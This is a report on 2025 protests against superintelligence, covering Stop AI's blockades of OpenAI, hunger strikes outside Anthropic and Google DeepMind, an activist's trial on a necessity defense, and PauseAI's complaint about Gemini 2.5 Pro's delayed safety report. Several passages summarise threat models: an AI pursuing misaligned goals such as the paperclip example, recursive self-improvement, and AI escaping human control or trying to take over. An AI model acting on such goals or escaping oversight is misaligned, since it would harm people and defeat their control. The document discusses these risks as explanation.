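# Hunger Strikes and Protests at AI Company Offices Against Superintelligence in 2025

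## Superintelligence, the companies building it and the groups opposing it

During 2025, activists in San Francisco and London protested at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted these frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, to stop trying to build AI that surpasses human beings. Some activists demonstrated lawfully, while others blocked OpenAI's doors until police arrested them. In September, three men went on hunger strike, one outside Anthropic and two outside Google DeepMind.

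### AGI, superintelligence and the fear of extinction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is one that far exceeds them in nearly all of it. In practice people blur the two. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires more than matching humans. The protest group Stop AI (2025) quoted that definition in a press release and uses "AGI" for any AI smarter than a human. Protesters who oppose AGI are therefore usually opposing superintelligence as well.

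Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses it to mean a system that can do anything a person can do through a computer, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and do so with more skill than the most capable people alive.

Much of the worry is that AGI might turn into superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. Each successor would be better at AI research than the system that made it, so progress could speed up with every round, and people might lose the ability to follow it or intervene. Stop AI's founding proposal puts the point of no return at the moment when AI can invent new AI better than the best human expert. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher and one of the two London hunger strikers, similarly wrote that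 the real danger comes when AI can automate its own research and development, in an essay excerpted in Briefly's *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*.

The usual argument that superintelligence could kill people is that a system much more capable than humans could get its way against them. If its goals differ even slightly from what people want, it may treat them as an obstacle. Morgan (2026), in a report on Stop AI, retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and does so even if that means eliminating the human race. Stop AI also argues that nobody should build a smarter-than-human system, because no experiment could show in advance that it will never pursue a goal that leads to human extinction. No technology could meet that standard, so the argument also depends on the claim that a failure here would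 be irreversible. Other people worry more about the system's owners, who might use it to wage war or spread disease.

Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks any figure is a wild guess and the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The experts also mean different things by doom, from literal extinction to the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Their figures show how worried informed people are, but they don't measure the risk itself.

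### What company leaders said, and what protesters made of it

The heads of the companies had given much the same warning as their critics. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories listed under the *Statement on AI Risk* include Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

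The center kept the sentence short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. But the sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so someone could sign it while thinking that the risk was small, or that the best way to reduce it was to build AI carefully themselves.

A few months later, Amodei went further and estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, in a podcast interview of 6 October 2023, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* reported the estimate as covering any catastrophe with far-reaching consequences for human civilization, which includes outcomes well short of extinction, though it is often repeated as a chance of extinction. On 17 September 2025, with a hunger striker on his seventeenth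 day outside Anthropic's offices, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei still gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

The protesters treated all this as an admission of risk. Guido Reichstadter, the man outside Anthropic, told The San Francisco Standard (*Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025) that the company was building "technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". In London, Sheremet, who fasted beside Trazzi, cited Hassabis's signature on the 2023 statement as one of his reasons for protesting. Stop AI's press release quoted Altman saying that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". It also quoted his remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Stop AI presented that remark as serious, though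 it sounds like a dark joke.

A chief executive has a commercial reason to deny that his product is dangerous, so when he concedes the danger he is more credible than an activist making the same claim. Citing him also lets activists avoid a technical argument they might lose. They can then focus on who may impose the risk on everyone else, rather than whether it exists. One of Reichstadter's three demands was that Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

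But a company can admit that its work is risky without admitting wrongdoing. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation may kill him admits no fault. The surgeon has the patient's consent, though, and the protesters say AI companies lack consent. More cynical critics see talk of extinction as advertising, since it implies that the product is immensely powerful. That suspicion was still around in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger posted that the odds of human extinction within a decade were above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took his post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Axios rejected that reading and pointed out that leading figures in the field had said similar things for years.

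The companies answer that the technology is coming anyway. Amodei has argued that stopping it is unworkable because the method is simple and others would continue if any one developer gave up. Part of his reasoning comes from what he and his colleagues saw at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recounted that they had become convinced of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI models grow more capable as their builders train them with more data and computing power. If that is right, no secret technique keeps rivals out. They left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, believing that if someone is going to build powerful AI, the leading developers should be people who take its dangers seriously.

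Protesters find this self-serving. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* relayed Reichstadter's point that nobody could guess Amodei's fears from the way Anthropic had expanded, with some $13 billion raised in its latest funding round. Every company in a race can also say that the others would go on without it, and when all of them say so, they help to make the prediction true. Trazzi tried to address this problem by asking Google DeepMind only for a conditional pause, a promise to halt frontier development if all other major developers do the same. A company that races only because its rivals do should find that promise fairly easy to make. However, it binds nobody until every major developer joins, and the companies' argument about foreign competitors applies fully to it.

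### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two groups with similar names organised most of the protests. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that March, in which more than a thousand technologists and researchers called for a pause in AI development. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

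PauseAI wants a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", as quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It uses lawful methods, including small demonstrations at company offices. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* describes one in London in the summer of 2025, when members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind. The group's leaders do not expect such protests to change a company's behaviour by themselves. Da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a broad civic movement makes governments' efforts to control AI more likely to succeed.

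The American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a biologist by training. In 2026 the international group cut ties with it in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, objecting to attacks on people's character.

Sam Kirchner and Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI before they started Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI's press release names a third co-founder, Derek Allen, whom most press accounts leave out. Stop AI differed from PauseAI in its aim and its methods. In an interview during his fast, *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, Reichstadter explained that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, while PauseAI holds that nobody should build it until they can do so safely.

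Stop AI's proposal to governments goes well beyond superintelligence. It calls on them to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to disband the companies that make such models. A new federal agency, staffed only by people who already believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, would oversee AI. AI-generated text, images, audio and video would all be illegal. The proposal would also limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a neural network, at first to 10²⁵, roughly what GPT-4 took, and later to 10¹². The group appears to have confused the total number of operations in training with the speed of a computer, because it compares the lower limit with the speed of IBM's Watson, a computer from 2011. A modern graphics card performs 10¹² operations in less than a second, so the lower limit, taken literally, would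 outlaw nearly every neural network in use.

Stop AI and PauseAI both reject violence, but Stop AI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, split from PauseAI over civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open and nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end. The two men wanted to use it, and PauseAI forbids it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces a later statement in which PauseAI US said its leadership had not let the two men carry out illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so they founded their own group. Stop AI defends lawbreaking on the grounds of how great it believes the danger is. It wrote in its proposal that a criminal record does not matter "if we're all dead". The group planned to use blockades and ordinary protests to draw in 3.5 percent of the population, a threshold it took from research on campaigns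 against tyrannical governments.

Reichstadter's hunger strike was not a Stop AI action. Morgan reports that he had left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes, although several accounts from that autumn still describe him as a member. Stop AI later said it had removed him.

### How a hunger strike works on its target

An ordinary strike or a blockade hurts the opponent, who gives in when the damage becomes worse than meeting the demand. A hunger strike seems to reverse this, because the person making the demand suffers. The Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs calls such acts "communicative suffering". His *When Costs are Benefits* (2014) groups refusing to eat with long marches, willingly being arrested and, at the extreme, suicide. Summarising his research in *Self-inflicted suffering as protest*, Biggs says that suffering can become a source of power because it signals commitment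 and can stir guilt or anger in those who watch.

A hunger strike works as a signal because it involves hardship. Anyone can claim insincerely that AI threatens everyone's life, but hardly anyone goes weeks without food for a cause they don't believe in. Lai, a philosopher, makes the same argument about civil disobedience, which he thinks persuades because protesters endure hardship, mainly through punishment by the state. By that reasoning, the arrests at OpenAI and the fasts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent the same kind of message. They show that the protesters were sincere, but sincere people can still be mistaken.

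A hunger striker who relies on guilt needs a target who could end the fast and would feel some responsibility for letting it go on. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop its work, which a company was unlikely to do for one protester, but he also said that he would go on until Amodei agreed to meet him. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Futurism. A chief executive can easily grant a meeting, so refusing one is harder to excuse. A commenter under Reichstadter's statement, in the thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, similarly thought Anthropic a better target than more reckless companies, because many of its employees care about safety and might argue about the strike, and because its chief executive, who had himself warned of the danger, would look inconsistent if he acted against the striker.

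People have long disagreed about whether such pressure is persuasion or blackmail. Gandhi saw his own fasts as pleas to fellow Indians but condemned the hunger strikes of British suffragettes and Irish republicans as coercive, as Inquest recounts. The political theorist Guy Aitchison, in an interview for Faculti's *Fragility as strength* (2022), discusses the tactic as communication, coercion and expression, and the 2025 fasts had elements of all three. They publicised a warning and put the companies in the awkward position of ignoring a hunger striker in front of the press. Reichstadter also had a motive that did not depend on anyone's reply, saying, "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster."

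The main protests of the year were these:

| Date in 2025 | Place | Who | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | Protesters blocked the office doors; police arrested three | Transformer |
| Shortly before 4 July | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Members staged a mock trial | Loubser |
| 25 July | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | The group called a two-hour demonstration | Stop AI |
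| From 1 September | Anthropic, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter | He fasted for 30 days | Morgan |
| From early September | Google DeepMind, London | Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet | Both fasted; Trazzi stopped first, on doctors' advice | The San Francisco Standard |
| Early December | OpenAI, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter | He went to jail for allegedly defying an order to stay off the premises | Goldman |
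| Late in the year | San Francisco City Hall | Stop AI | Members held "A Vigil for Humanity" | Morgan |

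## The blockades of OpenAI's offices and the trial that followed

Stop AI began obstructing OpenAI a year before the hunger strikes. On 12 September 2024, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside the company's office at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco, according to Stop AI's notice inviting supporters to their trial. They blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September and again on 21 October. The two men were due in court on 6 January 2025. The group expected the trial to start a few weeks later, but no member of Stop AI stood trial in San Francisco until 2026.

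KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described Stop AI as mostly a small group who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved from Seattle to found it. Reichstadter, who had left two teenage children in Miami, had more experience of breaking the law in protest than Kirchner. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Goldman adds that he once chained himself to a security fence.

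### The plan: arrest, then a jury

Shortly before the blockade of 21 October 2024, Stop AI's organisers published their plan. They would sit down peacefully in front of the Florida Street gate at noon, and the police would arrest them. Once released, they would block the gate again, and keep doing so until a court held them in custody to await trial. At the trial they would plead the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organisers acknowledged that climate activists had tried the same defense with mixed results.

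In its press release, the group claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. One organiser, commenting on the release, expected less. The organiser thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but that stopping AI would then take many communities working to restrict its data, uses and hardware. The group also cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. The organiser pointed out that answering a poll takes no effort and doubted that most Americans felt strongly about the matter yet.

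The organisers hoped that if a jury accepted the necessity defense, they would be free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors until the company stopped doing harm. But an acquittal could not have protected them from prosecution for later blockades, because one jury's verdict does not bind the next. The plan makes more sense as a way of getting publicity, since a trial would require twelve jurors to listen to the case against AI for several days.

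Readers of Stop AI's plan mostly objected to how the group presented its case. The press release stated, in bold and highlighted in red, that AGI had a more than 99 percent probability of causing human extinction. One reader warned that people would see only that claim, discover that only a fringe believed it, even among experts who worry about AI, and dismiss the group as cranks. Climate protesters could at least point to a large body of science. The same reader disliked the exclamation marks and frequent capital letters, and advised the group to test its texts on people who had never heard of AI safety.

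Another reader replied that climate science does not support a substantial risk of human extinction either, and that this had not stopped groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. A short argument followed over whether Extinction Rebellion predicts human extinction or is named after the extinction of other species. Either way, the reply's point was that the public rarely checks an activist's figures against expert opinion. This is probably true of passersby at a demonstration, but it is less true of a jury, because a prosecutor can check the figures in front of them.

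The organiser thanked the critic and broadly agreed about the wording, but had already defended the figure itself at length. The organiser had argued that failures will eventually build up in a complex system that keeps modifying itself, and that no method of control can catch them all. The hardware also works well in conditions that would kill people, so the machines would eventually reshape their surroundings to suit themselves. Even if correct, this argument shows only that extinction will happen at some point. The organiser thought it made "no sense" to expect AGI within a year. That was an awkward position for a group about to tell a court that it had acted in an emergency, though the organisers also planned to testify about more immediate harms. They had accused OpenAI of producing disinformation and deepfakes, for instance.

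### The chained doors

On 22 February 2025 the group went to OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street, where a KQED reporter watched Kirchner announce through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the company's doors. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He then sat down in front of the door with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley who had spent about forty years at City College of San Francisco.

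OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. According to the prosecutors' account of the trial evidence, the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the group that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain from the door. Transformer counted three arrests, including Reichstadter's.

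Levy reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that the activists had chained themselves to the doors to keep employees from going to work, but the prosecutors and KQED both describe a chain on the doors and people sitting in front of it. There were few employees to keep out, since 22 February was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have delayed any research. The defendants still readily admitted to KQED that they had prevented business operations as charged, because they wanted the attention a trial would bring.

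Stop AI called a milder demonstration for the afternoon of Friday, 25 July 2025, outside OpenAI's office at 1455 Third Street, under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The group repeated its call for a permanent ban, but in its press release it replaced the earlier figure of 99 percent with an estimate of 19 percent from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Readers of the 2024 plan had asked for roughly this change. They had also given advice about tone, which seems to have had less effect, judging by the slogan.

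### The necessity defense in California

A defendant who pleads necessity concedes the act and asks the jury not to punish it. California judges explain the defense to jurors with a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Under it, a defendant must prove six things:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
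2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant must prove that each of the six points is more likely true than not. That is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but failing on one point loses the whole defense. Activists who want to put AI before a jury must also get past a judge, who has to instruct the jury on necessity only if the defense has produced "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find necessity proved.

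Stop AI could meet some of these requirements fairly easily. Its members had done nothing to bring superintelligence closer, which satisfies the sixth. On the third, a padlocked door at a closed office is a very small danger compared with human extinction, although a chained exit could be dangerous in a fire.

Sincerity, the fourth requirement, also looks easy to meet where AI is concerned, but the jury has to consider what the defendants believed about the blockade too. Before the November 2025 hearing, Kaufmyn told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". People willing to go to jail over such a belief probably hold it. But Kaufmyn also had to believe that chaining that door was necessary to prevent the catastrophe. Her case was weaker if she saw blockades mainly as a way to attract attention, as the organiser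 who commented on the 2024 plan did.

Expert opinion helps the defense with the fifth requirement, that a reasonable person would probably have thought the blockade necessary. A juror can accept this without concluding that AI will probably kill everyone, because a modest chance of a vast harm can justify a good deal. Someone who smashes a car window to free a child on a hot day doesn't have to be sure that the child would have died. Stop AI could also quote warnings from the people building the technology, including Altman. Again, though, the reasonable person has to approve of the act and not merely share the fear, and might not approve of this one, since OpenAI would be open again on Monday and had competitors.

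An emergency is much harder to show. The notes to the standard instruction refer to harm "in the immediate future". The defendant in *P. v. Pettway CA3*, a California Court of Appeal case, relied on an earlier formulation, under which the peril must be imminent and there must be no time to turn to the authorities, unless doing so would be futile. Kaufmyn's timeframe of one to three years is hard to reconcile with that standard. The July press release also weakened the argument by quoting Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI would try to take over within five to twenty years.

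Advance planning is also a problem for the necessity defense. In an animal-rights case, a trial judge said that when a danger is supposed to be so immediate, "there is some inherent conflict with affirmatively organizing an event to combat it" (Nonhuman Rights Project, *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10*, transcript, 2025). Stop AI had announced the hour and address of its October 2024 blockade beforehand.

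The group's best answer is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. If an AI system could permanently escape human control, waiting until it started killing people would be pointless, and the emergency would be the approach of the point of no return. That seems right ethically, but in court the defendants would still have had to explain why that point was so near on 22 February 2025 that they had to act then. Kaufmyn herself put the danger at a year or more away.

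A necessity defense also depends on whether the defendants had a legal alternative. The police had offered them one, which was to protest on the sidewalk a few feet from the door. They could also have turned to elections, lobbying or the lawful campaigning that PauseAI was already doing. In *People v. Miceli*, according to LexPlug's summary, a California appeal court upheld a trial judge's refusal to give the necessity instruction because the defendant had not shown that complaining to law enforcement would have been futile.

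Stop AI would reply that lawful means had already failed, since no government had banned anything even though company leaders had signed public warnings and polls showed majorities in favour of restraint. A sidewalk protest lets people express a fear but does nothing to remove its cause, so it may not be an "adequate" alternative. This argument is serious, but it also counts against the blockade, because if years of lawful warnings couldn't stop OpenAI, it is hard to believe that a chain the police cut off the same day could.

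The necessity defense does sometimes widen what the law excuses. The notes to the instruction cite the case of a homeless man whom a California court found entitled to plead necessity against a ban on sleeping in parks. He needed sleep and had no money for a bed, so lying down in the park directly prevented the harm he faced. The connection between locking an office door and protecting the human race is much less direct.

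Another possible defense for activists in California is mistake of law, which doesn't require them to prove that there was an emergency. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes an appeal in which the court rejected necessity but held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue that he mistakenly believed necessity made his conduct legal. An honest mistake of that kind can defeat a charge that requires specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which prosecutors also brought against Kaufmyn. The defendant does need evidence of good faith, and the man in that case had obtained opinions in advance from a law professor and a former prosecutor.

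### The subpoena and another arrest

In November 2025, Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with Steve Kerr, the Golden State Warriors' head coach, when someone from the city's public defender's office jumped up and handed Altman a subpoena to testify at the activists' trial. Reichstadter told KQED that the point was to have Altman "testify to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

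The stunt made national news, but its legal value was limited. Altman could have confirmed under oath that he took the danger seriously, which would have helped show that the activists' fear was reasonable. He could not have told the jury much about whether a sidewalk protest was an adequate alternative, or whether the danger was imminent enough to justify the chain.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had failed to appear. He had just broken with Stop AI after an alleged assault on another member, and soon disappeared. The court moved the trial to 5 December and then to 29 January 2026.

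Reichstadter, who had by then also fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic, did not wait for the trial before protesting again. On 3 December he posted that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, although a judge had ordered him to stay off the company's premises after an earlier arrest. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day, and on 5 December he was still in the county jail without bond. The organisers had written in 2024 that they would block OpenAI until a court kept them in custody, as a court was now doing with Reichstadter. But it was holding him for allegedly disobeying the judge's order, which gave him no opportunity to argue about superintelligence.

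The court quashed the Altman subpoena that same month, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. When her own trial began, Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to reissue it.

### Kaufmyn before the jury

Stop AI had billed the trial as the first in history at which ordinary jurors would consider whether AI might wipe out humanity. The trial began in 2026 with Kaufmyn as the only defendant. About 20 supporters, most of them in red, gathered on the steps of City Hall an hour before she was due in court. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, as the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear.

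David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, spoke for her side. He urged people to take nonviolent direct action at once, because "these companies have put a gun to all of our heads". His comparison suits the necessity defense well, since nobody expects a person in immediate danger to try political channels first. But it assumes that the danger from AI is that immediate, which was the hardest thing for the defense to prove.

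Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the plea, and less if he did not. She faced up to a year in jail but guessed she would get about 30 days. She told Gazetteer SF that she was "just focused on getting the message out".

The jurors may not have been free to acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity, although later news coverage implied that they were. They heard testimony about the dangers of AI from an expert witness, Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI. After the verdict, Kaufmyn said his testimony had made her expect a different result, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that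 the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law, which would mean that the jurors had considered that question.

That makes it likely that Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider the necessity defense, but it doesn't prove it, because Russell's testimony could also have served to show that Kaufmyn acted in good faith, as a mistake-of-law defense requires. The prosecutors did not mention necessity when they announced the result. A guilty verdict also would not show which of the necessity defense's six requirements the jurors thought was unmet. They might have believed everything Russell said about superintelligence and still thought that Kaufmyn should have moved to the sidewalk. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary people think about the danger of AI, which Stop AI had wanted the trial to reveal.

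The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced the convictions on 9 June 2026. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanors:

| Offence | Section of the California Penal Code |
|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 |
| Refusing to disperse at a riot | 409 |

The last of these sounds worse than it was, because Section 409 also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave, and nobody described the sit-in as violent. Jenkins nevertheless welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She also praised the police for trying to accommodate the protest. That was the prosecution's stronger point, because the group had been offered the sidewalk, so the case was about where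 it could protest rather than its right to protest.

### The sentence, and what OpenAI did

Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, but had to serve only seven because each day served counts as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. It barred Kaufmyn from the sidewalk a few feet from the door, where police had been willing to let her protest lawfully in February 2025.

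Mishaan also told Gazetteer SF that Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", which would leave three of the four convictions. News reports in August, including Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, still listed the charge, but Mishaan is the better authority because he argued the case.

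Kaufmyn, then 69, began her jail term on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) and reports in several other outlets described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had already been held in the same county's jail after his arrest the previous December, so the description is accurate only if "jailed" means serving a sentence.

Her jail term drew far more attention than her trial. An American news programme broadcast her voice from the San Francisco County Jail, and outlets in Britain and Israel covered her story. She used the broadcast to warn that AI may kill everyone, but she spent more of it on surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the use of AI in the war in Gaza. These harms were easier for listeners to recognise than superintelligence, but they were further from what Stop AI had hoped to present to a jury, and blockading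 OpenAI's offices would have done little to prevent most of them.

OpenAI said very little throughout. It called the police in February 2025 and did not answer KQED's requests for comment in December. A lawyer for Altman also declined to comment. The company had no need to debate extinction with the protesters, because after the police took over, prosecutors made the case against them and the courts kept them away from the building. Only the subpoena threatened to draw Altman into the argument, and his lawyers had it quashed.

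After the sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was shifting its attention from company executives to the politicians in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College. Lobbying him is the kind of legal alternative a court would have expected her to try first, though a city supervisor has no obvious power to ban superintelligence.

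No verdict has been reported for either of the men charged with Kaufmyn. Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026, according to UnHerd. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, and he called again for a ban from the City Hall steps, at times close to tears. Kirchner still had not come back, and at the same gathering Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

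## PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind over a missing safety report

On Monday, 30 June 2025, while Stop AI's members were awaiting trial in San Francisco, PauseAI protesters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's office in London. It concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model that Google had released in March without a safety report. The protest was lawful, and its organisers asked only that Google keep promises it had already made.

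PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the event as the group's biggest protest yet. The organisers predicted more than 100 people, and 100 had signed up on the event page, but both figures predate the protest, so the actual turnout is uncertain. The protest was still much larger than one two years earlier, when, Loubser recalled, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart protested as a pair in London's Knowledge Quarter. Ella Hughes, who organised the mock trial, said the company needed reminding that "people are paying attention, even if the politicians are letting things slide".

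### What Google promised at Seoul

In May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, agreed to a set of voluntary promises at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. PauseAI's complaint depends on the exact wording of those promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full.

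Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or their home governments. Under paragraph VII, they are open with the public about how they do this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. A company can therefore comply without using outside testers, but it must disclose this.

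The signatories also promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. However, none of these passages sets a deadline.

Google had made similar promises before. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Those reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them.

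### What was missing, and for how long

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as beating rival systems "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. On 2 April a spokesperson told the reporters Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had evaluated the model.

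The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". Google planned to gather feedback from a limited release and publish the card when the model launched properly. But TIME pointed out that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave the results of five automated tests comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, the newer model's text answers broke Google's content rules less often, by 3.6 percentage points. The card also listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for detecting dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or hacking, but gave no results for them. It did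 not mention outside testers.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, but said the company might have been holding back the results until a wider launch. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

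On 28 April Google added the missing results. They appear in the May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which compares the model with "critical capability levels", the points at which it could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of them, but it crossed an alert threshold for hacking, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. The version released in March solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's main set of hacking tests. Google responded with plans to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

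This is the best evidence that the delay mattered. The model was not dangerous by Google's measure, but the public did not learn that it had set off a warning until a month after getting access to it. People would have learned of a worse result late too.

Google also disclosed in the updated card that outside testers had examined whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it did not name them or publish their findings. This left a gap on chemical weapons, because Google had not run its own open-ended tests there. In such tests, experts judge the model's answers to detailed questions. Google noted that the outside testers had covered chemistry.

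### Whether Google broke its word

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI argued that Google had violated only the spirit of paragraph I, by publishing late and initially leaving out any external testing. But it accused Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, because the company had not disclosed whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

PauseAI's event page, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, at first said that Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release. The group's website later described what Google had signed, which was a pledge to consider such evaluators' results "as appropriate". The correction matters because this pledge did not commit Google to any outside testing.

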